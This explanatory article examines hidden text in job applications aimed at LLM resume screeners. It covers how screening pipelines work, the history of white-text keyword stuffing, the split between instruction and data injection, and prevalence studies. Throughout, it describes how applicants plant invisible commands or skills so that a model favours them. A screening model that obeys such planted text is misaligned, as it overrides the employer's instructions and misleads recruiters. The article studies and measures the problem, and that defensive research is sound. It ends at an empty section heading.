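# Hidden instructions in job applications and the integrity of AI resume screening

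## How does a resume reach a language model, and what is a hidden instruction?

Many employers sort job applications with software before a person reads them. The main tool is the applicant tracking system (ATS), which employers use to collect, search, sort and often score applications. Several ATS vendors have added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise resumes or to score, rank or classify them against a job description. A hiring tool that does this is an LLM screener. Some applicants have responded by putting text in their resumes that people cannot see but the software reads, hoping for a higher rating. Security researchers treat this as a case of prompt injection, a weakness that affects language models wherever they process documents from strangers. Hiring makes the problem worse because, as *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) points out, applicants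 write the documents used to assess them.

### From upload to the recruiter's screen

Suppose an applicant for a data engineering job uploads a two-page PDF resume. The ATS first extracts the text by copying the characters out of the file, without most of the layout. A scanned resume is a picture of a page and may contain no characters to copy. This is presumably why Jobvite's *Talent Fit* accepts a PDF if it is "a text PDF", according to its help page for recruiters.

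The software then parses the extracted text, sorting it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. Microsoft tells applicants on its careers site that an AI parser extracts their contact details, education and work experience, and that the tool then infers further skills, which applicants can see and correct. Parsing can also be done without a language model. The job site Indeed describes parsers that look for set keywords, use the grammar of the surrounding phrase, or work statistically.

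Matching then compares the resume with the job. The crudest way is to count shared terms. A more flexible way is to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In a tutorial from the database company SingleStore, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This total, called the dot product, is higher for closer matches. Only the top matches go on to a language model to be assessed. An embedding also comes from a neural network, but that network outputs only numbers and cannot carry out a request in the text. The payroll and HR company ADP also bases its rating on measures of closeness. According to ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ* (2026), the product computes separate sub-scores for experience, role and skills, then weights them into a rating from "excellent match" to "low match".

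When screening software uses a language model, it sends the model instructions, the job description or criteria, and the resume text. The model returns a list of skills, a summary, a score or a verdict, which the recruiter sees beside the applicant's name. Vendors divide this work quite differently.

PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a narrow role for the model, which extracts skills from the job description and the resume and maps one set onto the other. Ordinary fixed code computes the match score. The system also writes a short narrative about the applicant's fit. Recruiters can change the skills and their weights before matching starts, and PageUp warns them against treating the result as the most important factor in a decision.

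Employ, the company behind Lever, Jobvite and JazzHR, leaves much more of the assessment to the model. Its *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a model that receives the job description and an anonymised resume, with instructions to act as a recruiter. The model returns a yes-or-no judgement of fit with an explanation, without using a scoring formula. Text that sways the model therefore affects the verdict directly. In PageUp's design, a command to award a top score would reach a component that doesn't award scores, but an altered list of extracted skills would still feed into the score calculation.

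Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* falls somewhere between the two. The employer writes a short prompt for each criterion, and the model marks each applicant as meeting it, not meeting it or undecided. Recruiters can sort applicants by the percentage of criteria met, filter them and act on the filtered list in bulk. In Greenhouse, recruiters choose and weight the criteria. The software then sorts applicants into categories from "Strong match" to "Limited match", and a recruiter can override the category. Greenhouse names OpenAI as the provider for this feature.

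Greenhouse states that its tool never advances or rejects anyone automatically, and the other three also present theirs as aids to recruiters. Even if a recruiter makes every decision, the software's ordering can determine in practice who gets considered. A recruiter with several hundred applications who starts at the top of a sorted list may fill the interview slots before opening the resumes at the bottom.

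### How many employers screen this way

The main surveys are American, and none of them measures the use of LLM screeners separately. Their questions are about "AI", which may include older matching software. The surveys also differ in their respondents and in what counts as use.

The lowest figures come from the best samples. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of US businesses using AI for any purpose at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the same survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms used AI, most often in sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Human resources was not in the top three, so at most 41% of those users, or about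 7% of all firms, can be using AI there. But most firms are small and rarely hire, so an applicant is more likely to apply to a large employer than a count of firms suggests. Weighted by employment, overall AI use in the same study is 32%.

Surveys of people who work in hiring give higher figures. SHRM, the US association for HR professionals, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Recruiting included scheduling interviews and placing job ads as well as screening, so at most 27% of the organisations in the sample screened with AI. AI use in HR was more common in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the wider population of employers, and its report gives the sample as 1,908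 in one place and 1,722 in another. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed just over 300 executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals, and 54% reported some use of AI in human resources.

The highest figures for AI screening come from companies that sell resume-writing tools and have some interest in job seekers worrying about software. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) found that 58% of 1,500 hiring managers used AI to screen resumes and applications, up from 35% in 2025. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a figure of 35% for screening or ranking, from a separate Resume Genius survey of 1,000 hiring managers that was also published as a 2026 report. These companies' figures for automatic rejection also conflict. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) found that 19% of hiring managers used AI to screen out applications before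 any human review. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* gives 65% for much the same practice, from a survey by the rival firm MyPerfectResume. Respondents must have understood the two questions differently, or the two surveys reached very different groups.

Question wording also affects the official figures. The Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about AI use in any business function, including human resources (Federal Reserve, 2026). Based on the Census and SHRM figures, probably only a minority of US employers use AI to screen applicants, though large employers probably do so far more often.

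### Why the page and the extracted text differ

A PDF specifies which characters a viewing program should draw, where to place them, and in what font, size and colour. An extraction program collects the characters but usually ignores how they would look, so a passage that nobody could make out on the page looks like every other line in the extracted text. Hidden text is text in a resume file that software extracts but a person viewing the page does not see.

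Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built one of their detection methods on this gap. Their software makes an image of each page, extracts the text separately, and has a model that handles both images and text list whatever appears only in the text. The model must also judge whether somebody hid the passage on purpose, because a file that renders badly can also cause mismatches. Whether or not the text was hidden on purpose, a recruiter who checks the screening model's verdict against the resume on the screen is reading a different document from the one the model processed.

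### One stream of text

The extracted text can do harm mainly because the model may not treat it purely as material to assess. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt, the input to a language model, as an instruction combined with data. In screening, the employer or vendor writes the instruction and the applicant writes much of the data. The screening program joins them into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Developers have trained these models to act on requests in text, and the tokens carry no proof of who wrote them.

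Suppose an employer instructs a model to rate a resume from 0 to 100, and the applicant has included a sentence in the resume asking the evaluator for a high rating. A human assistant would know that the second request came from the applicant because it was on the applicant's sheet of paper. The model receives both requests in one text, without that physical separation. It may follow the employer's request, follow the applicant's, or point out the attempt, depending on the model and on how the program put the prompt together.

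Developers can label the parts of a prompt and train a model to give priority to the employer's part. But the labels usually reach the model as more tokens in the same sequence, and training does not guarantee that the model will always follow them. The law firm Mintz tells employers in *AI Prompt Injections* that models cannot reliably separate a developer's trusted instructions from untrusted content in a document.

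Barach puts more of the blame on the surrounding software. In this account, an injection requires only that some of the applicant's text fall inside the part of the prompt that the model treats as instructions. A careless program makes this happen by pasting the resume straight after the employer's instructions with nothing in between. The account describes this worst case well, but it is less convincing as a description of every successful attack, because the model may still act on a sentence in a resume that the program has clearly marked off.

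### What counts as injection

Prompt injection means trying to change what a language model does by placing text in material it will process. Applicants' hidden text comes in two forms. Instruction injection tells the screener what to conclude about the applicant. Data injection contains no command but adds skills, experience or job requirements for the software to match.

Zhang and colleagues count data injection as a form of prompt injection, but Mintz does not. The choice of definition affects how common prompt injection appears to be, because more than 90% of the hidden prompts that Zhang and colleagues found in nearly 200,000 resumes contained no explicit instruction. The argument for Mintz's narrower definition is that a model that gives credit for a hidden list of skills has not mistaken data for an instruction. It is still doing the employer's task, but with planted evidence. The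 argument for the wider definition is that the applicant has the same aim in both cases and hides the text from the recruiter in both. Data injection and hidden instructions need different remedies, since a model that ignored every command in a resume would still count the planted skills.

Barach treats false but visible claims as a problem of truthfulness, separate from hidden instructions. This distinction is sensible because a recruiter can read an invented degree, ask about it and check it. Ordinary tailoring is even less like a hidden instruction. An applicant who moves relevant work to the top and uses the employer's term for something she has done shows the same true account to the person and the software.

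True skills listed in invisible text are harder to classify, since the applicant could have printed them openly. The list is still data injection, because the definition depends on concealment and the intent to influence the match, and the recruiter cannot question an entry she cannot see. But it is less deceptive than a hidden list of invented skills, and anyone deciding what to do about a flagged resume has reason to treat the two differently. A hidden copy of the job advertisement is a stranger case, because it makes no claim about the applicant. If it works, it does so by making the resume resemble the job.

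Whether visible praise in a resume counts as prompt injection depends on whom it addresses. An applicant who calls herself an outstanding engineer is engaging in ordinary self-promotion, addressed to any reader. A printed line telling the software to rate her highly is prompt injection, even though the text is not hidden. Barach's benchmark includes a visible note of this kind, while Zhang and colleagues study only prompts that human readers cannot see. A line that addresses the software and praises the applicant but gives no instruction falls between these two cases. Barach's detector looks for passages that address the evaluator instead of describing the candidate, and that seems the right test here too, since such a line has no use for a human reader.

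It may also be impossible to tell from the file alone whether hidden text is a deliberate injection or an accident, such as text left over from a template or produced by a faulty conversion.

The same hidden list of skills is data injection if an LLM screens the resume, but keyword stuffing if the employer's ATS only counts matching terms. Keyword stuffing means loading a resume with search terms, visibly or not, to raise its match with a job posting. Applicants seldom know which kind of software an employer uses. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that automated screening is common but cannot see how a given system works, and who is therefore targeting whatever reads the file.

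## How did applicants try to game screening software before language models?

Keyword stuffing is much older than LLM screeners, because employers began searching resumes by keyword in the late 1980s. Restrac introduced one of the earliest applicant tracking systems in 1988, according to SourceCon's *From Rolodex to AI*. Employers used it to scan paper resumes into a database, track applicants and search for candidates by keyword.

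Resumix, another early vendor, also had its software sort applicants. Sobotka, Leung and colleagues applied for a patent on the method in May 1989. The patent, *Method and apparatus for automatic categorization of applicants from resumes*, describes a program that looked for words on a prepared list of "buzzwords", each tied to a skill and a job category. "MacWrite", an early word processor, counted towards clerical work. Every buzzword started with the same weight, but the program halved the weight if the word appeared again elsewhere on the list, because a word that fits many jobs is weak evidence for any one of them. The program then added up the weights of the words in the resume for each job category and returned only the strong categories.

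The inventors noted that a skilled recruiter can tell an applicant's real talents from "fluff". Their scoring system could not, because it awarded points for a buzzword whenever it appeared in the resume. Another patent, *Recruitment vendor management system and method*, similarly criticized earlier products because their word searches ignored how long an applicant had worked with what the word named.

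### Why employers bought the software

Zielinski (2011), in *Applicant Tracking Systems Evolve*, recounts that employers at first wanted help storing and processing resumes, as well as protection against lawsuits, which more consistent hiring seemed to offer. Then applications moved online and their number became the main problem. Gilster (2000), in *Channeling the Resume Flood with Applicant Tracking Systems*, counted some 2.5 million resumes on the web, many of which applicants had sent to hundreds of companies at once. At the time, 76% of Fortune 500 companies posted jobs on their own sites, but fewer than 10% had software to manage the response.

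An average job posting drew almost 120 applicants by the early 2010s, and an average corporate posting drew 250 by the end of that decade, according to Fuller, Raman and colleagues in *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Starbucks received 7.6 million applications in a year for about 65,000 openings, or roughly 117 for each, according to a January 2012 Wall Street Journal article reproduced as Jobs & Hire's *Your Résumé vs. Oblivion* (2012). Companies had also cut their HR staff in the recession, leaving fewer recruiters. Employers still cite volume as their reason for automating. In Fortune (2026), the chief executive of Greenhouse describes employers who get hundreds or thousands of applications within a day or two.

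Lauren Weber, who wrote the Wall Street Journal article, explained in NPR's *Keeping Your Resume Out Of Online 'Oblivion'* (2012) how recruiters used the software. The employer chose keywords for each posting, and the system scored and ranked applicants against them. A recruiter with 200 applications might then open only the top 25 or 50. One expert told Weber that a search for "statistician" would probably miss an applicant who used the title "numerical modeler" for the same work.

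### Keyword stuffing and white text

Applicants who knew that screening software looked for matching keywords had a good reason to copy the employer's vocabulary. In *How to Beat the 'Black Hole'* (Weber 2012), two career experts advised job seekers to mimic the keywords in the job description as closely as possible, provided they had done the work described. Keyword stuffing goes beyond this ordinary tailoring by adding more and more terms. If each match adds to an applicant's score and nothing is deducted for having too many, a longer list can only help.

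A Wall Street Journal article from around the time of the 2008 recession, quoted in WBEZ's *Where all those resumes go…*, describes applicants who climbed the rankings by repeating phrases from the job description. Some employers had responded by buying software that compared applicants with their best existing staff.

A recruiter who opens a resume can see when it is crammed with search terms. Applicants could hide the terms by typing them in white on a white background, where only the software would pick them up. By January 2012 the trick was familiar enough that Weber's article warned against it, giving the example of false qualifications in a white font. On NPR two weeks later, Weber called the trick "a very good way to burn a bridge" and explained how recruiters caught it. When the system credited an applicant with keywords that the recruiter could not find on the page, the recruiter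 selected the whole document, which made the white words visible.

Hiding keywords in white text came back when employers began to advertise their use of AI. In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, the security researcher Schneier (2023) discussed a Washington Post report on applicants who hid a list of keywords or the entire job description, which contains nearly every term the employer could have chosen. He doubted that the trick would win anyone a job, because people would eventually notice the missing skills. In Fortune (2024), an executive at the staffing company ManpowerGroup acknowledged that white text could work on some systems. These reports rest on the opinions of recruiters and experts, and none measured how much a hidden list raised an applicant's ranking.

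Two changes in the software made the trick less effective. First, by the early 2010s, recruiters who clicked on a name in many systems saw the information the software had extracted, not the resume as the applicant had laid it out, according to CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems*. White text was as visible there as the rest. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?*, reports that most tracking software now makes all the text visible to the recruiter. Hidden text can still raise an applicant's ranking, but the recruiter may then see it. Second, some systems tried to calculate years of experience, which they could not do from a bare list of skills without dates or employers.

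Website owners had tried much the same thing on search engines. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) compares white-text keywords in resumes with the packing of meta-tags, descriptive terms in a web page's code that visitors do not normally see. Google announced in 2009 that it ignored the keywords meta-tag when ranking pages. Its spam policies also allow it to lower a page's ranking or remove the page from results for hidden text or keyword stuffing. Google can demote a site in every search, whereas an employer who finds white text can reject only that application, and the next employer will probably never hear of it.

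### Were qualified people filtered out?

Applicants often justified these tricks by arguing that the software rejected good candidates anyway, and some early evidence supported this. The consultancy Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal resume for a clinical scientist job and submitted it to a system from Taleo, then a leading vendor. CIO reports that the software failed to record one of the candidate's jobs because the date came before the employer's name, and that it missed several degrees. The resume scored 43% for relevance. The test covered only one resume in one system, and parsing has improved since. Recruiters quoted by ClearanceJobs (2026) describe parsing errors as rare and say they open the original file when one occurs.

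*Hidden Workers* is the largest study of the question. In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. In May and June they surveyed 8,720 current or former "hidden workers", their term for people who want a job or more hours but whom hiring processes tend to exclude. The group includes carers, veterans and the long-term unemployed.

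The best-known result is that 88% of employers believed their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skills jobs, which usually require some training but not a four-year degree, the figure was 94%. The researchers asked only employers with a recruiting management system, software that works alongside an ATS to score and rank candidates. They counted "always", "often" and "sometimes" as "yes", and between a quarter and a third of employers chose "sometimes". The figures show that employers widely recognised the problem, but they don't measure how many qualified candidates employers rejected.

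Among employers whose systems ranked or filtered middle-skills candidates, 48% said they filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. This filter removes parents returning to work and patients who have recovered from a long illness, whatever their skills. Employers also filtered on requirements they did not enforce when hiring. Only 21% said that all of their high-skills hires over the previous three years had met every requirement in the posting.

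Of the business leaders surveyed, 78% estimated that the filters eliminated at least half of middle-skills candidates, and 80% estimated that they eliminated more than half of high-skills candidates. These are guesses too, but the leaders had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Accenture, which sells consulting services, supported the study in kind, and Fuller was a paid member of one of its programmes. These ties may have influenced the recommendations more than the survey answers.

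In the same study, 63% of the employers surveyed had a recruiting management system, and more than 90% of those used it to filter or rank candidates. That is just under 60% of the whole sample. A very similar figure now circulates without this qualification. Dodds cites the World Economic Forum for the claim that more than 90% of employers rank or filter applications automatically.

### Where the 75% claim comes from

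Job seekers often hear that software rejects 75% of resumes before a person looks at them. Assaf (2020), in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, traced the claim across careers sites and found that most gave no source. The few that did named Preptel, a company that sold help getting resumes through tracking systems and closed in August 2013. Assaf found no published study behind the number.

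The claim grew stronger as it spread. CIO's article, which Assaf dates to 2012, credits Preptel with saying that tracking systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", but gives no sample or method. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) told a reader that the figure "probably came from a study" by Preptel. In Hrala's *Defeating Robots* (2019), the claim had become that no human ever sees 75% of resumes.

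Assaf calls the statistic false, but the missing source shows only that it is unsupported. Other estimates from the period differ widely. Recruiters in the piece quoted by WBEZ said a person viewed between 5% and 25% of online applications, which would leave at least 75% unseen. In the 2012 Wall Street Journal article, the management professor John Sullivan estimated that systems at many large companies screened out about half. Neither estimate comes with published data.

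Enhancv, a resume-building company, interviewed 25 American recruiters for *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, and nearly all said that people, rather than the screening software, make the rejections. Williams (2025) reports in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* that the recruiters used more than ten major tracking systems between them. The sample is tiny, and recruiters have an interest in the answer. College Recruiter (2026) disagrees with them, arguing that a low ranking amounts to a rejection.

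Much of this disagreement is about what counts as rejection. *Hidden Workers* reports that a corporate job with 250 applicants typically leads to four to six interviews, so about 98% of applicants would not get one even if a person read every resume. The number rejected is therefore a poor measure of the software. It matters more whether the software gives low rankings to people a recruiter would have chosen, and the employers in *Hidden Workers* thought that it did. Some employers do reject applicants automatically, often with "knockout" questions on the application form, such as whether the applicant has a required licence. Hidden text in a resume does not change the answers to those questions.

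### From keywords to instructions

Dodds describes prompt injection as the latest version of the invisible keyword. That description fits data injection almost exactly, and data injection accounts for most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found. With language models, applicants have lost one of the better excuses for hiding keywords. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that applicants are better off with these models because a model will not reject someone for using the wrong keyword. It can recognise that a numerical modeler does a statistician's work.

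Instruction injection is new because it targets the screening result directly, while a keyword can only add a match. In the Resumix design, a planted buzzword earned a limited number of points, and only if it was on the list. An applicant who planted every listed word would have matched them all, but would not have changed the rule for turning matches into a result. An applicant who plants an instruction asks for a favourable verdict without supplying any evidence for it or needing to guess which terms the employer chose.

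Peditto doubts that it is so easy. He argues that modern systems look for evidence on particular criteria, so an applicant would need to know in detail what the employer wants to write an effective instruction, and could simply use that knowledge to tailor the resume instead. This objection is more convincing for a product like Ashby's, where the model assesses each criterion separately, than for one like Employ's, where it gives a single assessment of fit.

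The risk to the applicant has also changed. A keyword matcher either counted a planted term or ignored it, and only a person could notice the trick. A language model may mention the hidden instruction in the summary it writes for the recruiter.

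## How many applications contain hidden text?

About one resume in a hundred contains text that appears to be deliberately hidden, according to the first large study to examine the files themselves. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 resumes from the recruiting platform hireEZ, and their software flagged 2,030 of them. Other figures are far higher. In one survey, 41% of American job seekers admitted to hiding text, and a large staffing company reports finding it in a tenth of the resumes it scans with AI. These figures measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement but not all.

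### The hireEZ resumes

The study used two sets of resumes, from which hireEZ had removed names and contact details. The Applicant Match set contains 83,277 resumes from the company's candidate-matching product, about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. The ATS set contains 113,405 resumes from several applicant tracking systems and runs from July 2019 to December 2025. The software flagged 993 resumes in the Applicant Match set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the ATS set (0.91%).

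Zhang and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the practice is widespread and not limited to one pool of applicants. The rates give some support for this, but both sets came through one company and the researchers ran the same detector on both, so a shared error would also make the rates look similar.

When the researchers checked a sample of flagged resumes by hand, they estimated that 86.1% of the flags were right. If that held for all 2,030 flagged resumes, about 1,750 would remain, or 0.89% of the total. The researchers call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the detector may also miss hidden text. They checked for misses by inspecting 100 resumes that two different detectors had cleared, and found none. But if 3% of the cleared resumes contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The true rate could therefore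 be a little under 1% or a few times higher, so 1% is better read as a central estimate than as a lower bound.

hireEZ also has a stake in the result. One of the researchers works there, another was its chief AI scientist while it collected the data, and the company now uses both detectors in its products.

### Mostly keywords, few commands

Data injection, which contains no command, made up 90.5% of the flagged resumes in the Applicant Match set and 95.7% in the ATS set. Instruction injection made up the other 9.5% (roughly 94 resumes) and 4.3% (roughly 45). Only about one resume in 1,400 contained a hidden command.

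*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, reports that at least 1% of the resumes contained hidden instructions. This overstates the number of commands more than tenfold because it also counts other hidden text, such as lists of programming languages.

Lists of skills were the most common hidden data. Other applicants hid descriptions of work experience, requirements copied from the job posting, or degrees and certificates. Among the few hidden commands, about 60% combined several techniques and about 28% were plain requests for a good result. The researchers found no computer-optimised strings, which are usually meaningless to a human reader and are common in academic work on prompt injection.

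Zhang and colleagues offer two guesses about why applicants prefer hiding data, such as qualifications, to hiding commands. Screening software may lose a stray command when it parses a resume into fields. Hidden qualifications may also be more reliable, since they can raise a score under many screening designs. Both guesses assume that applicants choose the method that works best, but applicants can seldom know which one does. Habit is a simpler explanation, since the hidden text in the study's 2019 resumes was already mainly data.

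Commands appeared in about 0.11% of resumes in the Applicant Match set, compared with 0.04% in the ATS set. The researchers see this as a possible sign of growth, because the Applicant Match resumes are more recent on average. But the two sets also came from different sources, and around 140 resumes are not many to infer a trend from.

### The jump in 2024 and the fall afterwards

Only the ATS set goes back far enough to show a trend. The share of flagged resumes stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from the second half of 2019 to the second half of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. If the resumes were spread evenly over the period, each half-year would contain about 8,700, and the software would have flagged about 105 in each half of 2024 and 58 in the second half of 2025. Chance would not readily produce a difference that large, but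 a change in which employers' systems supplied the resumes could account for some of it.

The Applicant Match set also shows a decline, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Individual months ranged from 0.8% to 1.6%.

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the prevalence of these resumes has increased noticeably "over the past one to two years". That describes the jump in 2024 well enough, but by the end of 2025 the rate in the ATS set was back in its 2019–2023 range.

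Kingery reports that the number of flagged resumes in the Applicant Match product rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, and describes the trend as accelerating. The researchers estimated this number by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of resumes the product handled. If the count rose sevenfold while the rate fell by a third, the total number of resumes must have grown about tenfold. Some of that growth may reflect new customers. The rising count matters to whoever has to deal with the flagged files, but it does not mean that applicants were becoming more inclined to hide text. The researchers could not estimate a count for the ATS set because they did not know how many resumes the systems received in total.

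The study did not test what caused the rise or the fall. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection drove the rise. They point to the "Sydney" episode of early 2023, when users manipulated Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and to the security organisation OWASP, which ranked prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on language models. This explanation is less convincing because most of the hidden text did not consist of commands. News about employers' use of AI seems more likely to have led applicants to hide keywords. In December 2024, Fortune cited a Resume Builder survey in which half of companies already used AI in hiring.

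The researchers suspect that the decline came from applicants growing more cautious as employers became aware of the trick. However, a New York Times report, republished as The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), drew on interviews with recruiters, companies and candidates, and concluded that hidden chatbot prompts became much more common in 2025. Both accounts could be right, because hidden keywords are so much more common than commands that a fall in keywords would outweigh even a steep rise in commands. Recruiters may also simply have noticed more commands once they knew to look for them.

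### Which applicants hide text

The differences between groups are small, and several are based on only a few resumes. Zhang and colleagues dropped any category with fewer than five flagged resumes, which removed applicants with only a high school education and those from Africa, South America and Oceania.

Applicants with a master's degree had slightly higher rates than those with a bachelor's: 1.26% against 1.07% in the Applicant Match set, and 1.14% against 0.95% in the ATS set. PhD holders had the lowest rates, at 0.56% and 0.57%, but these figures come from only seven and five flagged resumes. At the average rate for each set, the software would have flagged about 15 and 8.

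Among the experience groups in the Applicant Match set, people with 15 to 20 years of experience had the highest rate of hidden text, at 1.40%. That is 48 resumes, only about seven more than the average rate would give. People with more than 20 years had a rate of about 0.8% in both sets. In the ATS set, rates otherwise varied little with experience, from 0.76% to 1.08%.

Applicants with entry-level and executive job titles hid text at above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest rates. The researchers suggest that competition for early-career jobs and the high stakes of executive jobs push people towards manipulation. The early-career explanation is doubtful, because people with two years' experience or less hid text at about the average rate.

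Resumes from Asia (1.29%) and Europe (1.23%) had higher rates than those from North America (1.01%) in the Applicant Match set, and the same was true in the ATS set. The researchers urge caution about this comparison because job markets and application customs differ, and people who apply across borders may not be typical of their region.

The technology, information and media industry had the most flagged resumes, 279 in the Applicant Match set and 180 in the ATS set. Its rates, 1.26% and 1.04%, were close to average, so the large numbers mainly reflect how many applicants work in the industry. The same is true of engineering jobs (119 and 77 flagged resumes) and IT jobs (83 and 56). Marketing and project management had above-average rates in both sets. The highest rates were in fields such as media and communication and arts and design, but these were based on very few resumes. The detector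 also sometimes mistakes decorative text in the background colour for manipulation, and designers may well use more of it than applicants in other fields.

The study compares one trait at a time, so differences between degrees may partly reflect differences in occupation or region. None of the gaps is large enough to help an employer guess who has hidden text. Even among master's graduates in the Applicant Match set, the software cleared nearly 99%.

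### Employers' own counts

Greenhouse, whose hiring software handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the resumes it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star. That is almost the same figure as in the hireEZ study. Dodds reports that the rate was higher for jobs in tech, crypto and cybersecurity. Neither article explains how Greenhouse counted, so the agreement is encouraging but is not a proper replication.

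ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, reports a much higher figure. Max Leaming, its head of data analytics, told the New York Times that it detects hidden text in around 100,000 resumes a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the 10% applied only to resumes scanned with a new system called Sophie, and that the share of all resumes was probably a "single digit percentage".

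A broader definition might explain part of the difference. ManpowerGroup reports hidden text of any kind, while Zhang and colleagues counted only text that a language model classified as deliberate manipulation. But simple visual checks in their study flagged only about 2% of resumes as possibly containing hidden text, and the model ruled out around half of those. Counting every flagged resume would only have doubled their rate, and ManpowerGroup's is about ten times as high. The rest of the gap may come from the kinds of applicants a staffing firm attracts, which resumes it scans, or a more sensitive detector.

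Applicants may not have added all of this text themselves. Leaming suggested to Dodds that recruiters or resume-sending services could be responsible, since recruiters earn money from successful applications. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. The number of resumes with hidden text may therefore overstate the number of applicants who tried to cheat.

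Recruiters' accounts can make hidden text sound more common than it is. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she finds it almost every week. If 1% of resumes contained hidden text, a recruiter who checked 100 resumes a week would find one such resume a week on average.

### Why 41% of job seekers say they do it

The 41% figure comes from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), which reports a survey of 4,136 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Germany. Of the 1,200 American job seekers, 41% admitted to using prompt injections, which Greenhouse describes as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Of those who had not, 52% were considering it. Together, these figures would mean that 72% of American job seekers had used hidden text or were considering it.

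The figure applies only to the United States. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026), a summary of its findings for the other three countries, mentions prompt injections as an emerging pattern but gives no rate.

Greenhouse reported in the same year both that 41% of job seekers hid text and that 1% of resumes contained a trick. The figures differ partly because the survey counted people and the software counted resumes. Someone who tried the trick once and sent 50 ordinary applications would count fully in the survey but hardly at all in the software's total.

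This cannot explain the whole gap. If 41% of people hide text and they send as many applications as everyone else, a 1% rate would mean that they hide it in only about one application in 40. Applicants who take the trouble to alter a resume probably send it more often than that. One graduate interviewed by the New York Times used hers in about 30 of 90 applications.

Missed detections cannot explain the gap either. The researchers checked 100 cleared resumes and found no hidden text. If anything like 41% of resumes contained it, they would have found dozens of cases.

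The survey itself may have overstated the rate. Greenhouse's release gives neither the exact question nor the way the company found its respondents. "Prompt injection" is an unfamiliar term, and some people may have said yes because they had added keywords from the job posting in plain view, or had asked a chatbot to help them get past the software. Another result suggests that the survey's categories were broad: 36% of the American job seekers said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, which could include anyone who had blurred their background. The sample may also have contained unusually many people who use AI, or who answered carelessly. When a behaviour is rare, even a small share of careless answers can multiply its apparent rate.

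Greenhouse sells hiring software and recommends identity verification as one remedy for distrust in hiring, so it has some interest in reporting an alarming number. The 41% is weak evidence of how many applications contain hidden text, though it is better evidence that many job seekers have heard of tricks for getting past screening software and are willing to admit using them.

In the same survey, 22% of American hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompt injections in resumes. Like the 41%, this figure can be misread. It is the share of managers who have ever caught one, not the share of resumes that contain one. If 1% of resumes contained hidden text, a manager who received 100 resumes would have a 63% chance of getting at least one that did, but might not notice it.

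### Reported cases

The hireEZ resumes do not show who got an interview, and for ethical reasons the researchers chose not to test hidden text on live screening systems. Claims that hidden text works in real hiring therefore rest mostly on individual stories.

The most detailed case in The Star is that of a graduate who applied for roughly 60 psychology jobs with an ordinary resume in the spring of 2025 and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts that ChatGPT had helped her write, applied for roughly 30 more jobs, and got six interviews. A medical business hired her as a behavioural technician.

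If the two batches of applications were otherwise alike, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the altered resume only about once in 200 times. But she did not assign the two resumes to jobs at random. The second batch went out later, perhaps to different kinds of employers, and nobody knows whether they screened with a language model. Reporters and social media users are also more likely to pass on a striking success than an attempt that got no reply. Among thousands of people trying the trick, some would get results like hers even if hidden text did nothing.

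A Reddit story is even weaker evidence. After months without success, an applicant hid instructions in his resume and reported getting an interview in less than 24 hours, with two more scheduled that week. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* recounts the post but leaves open whether the hidden text caused the interviews.

Employers' accounts have the opposite bias, because employers can report only the hidden text that someone found. People Matters, citing Business Insider, describes a 2026 case in which Paul Lee, chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

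## Does hidden text change a language model's verdict?

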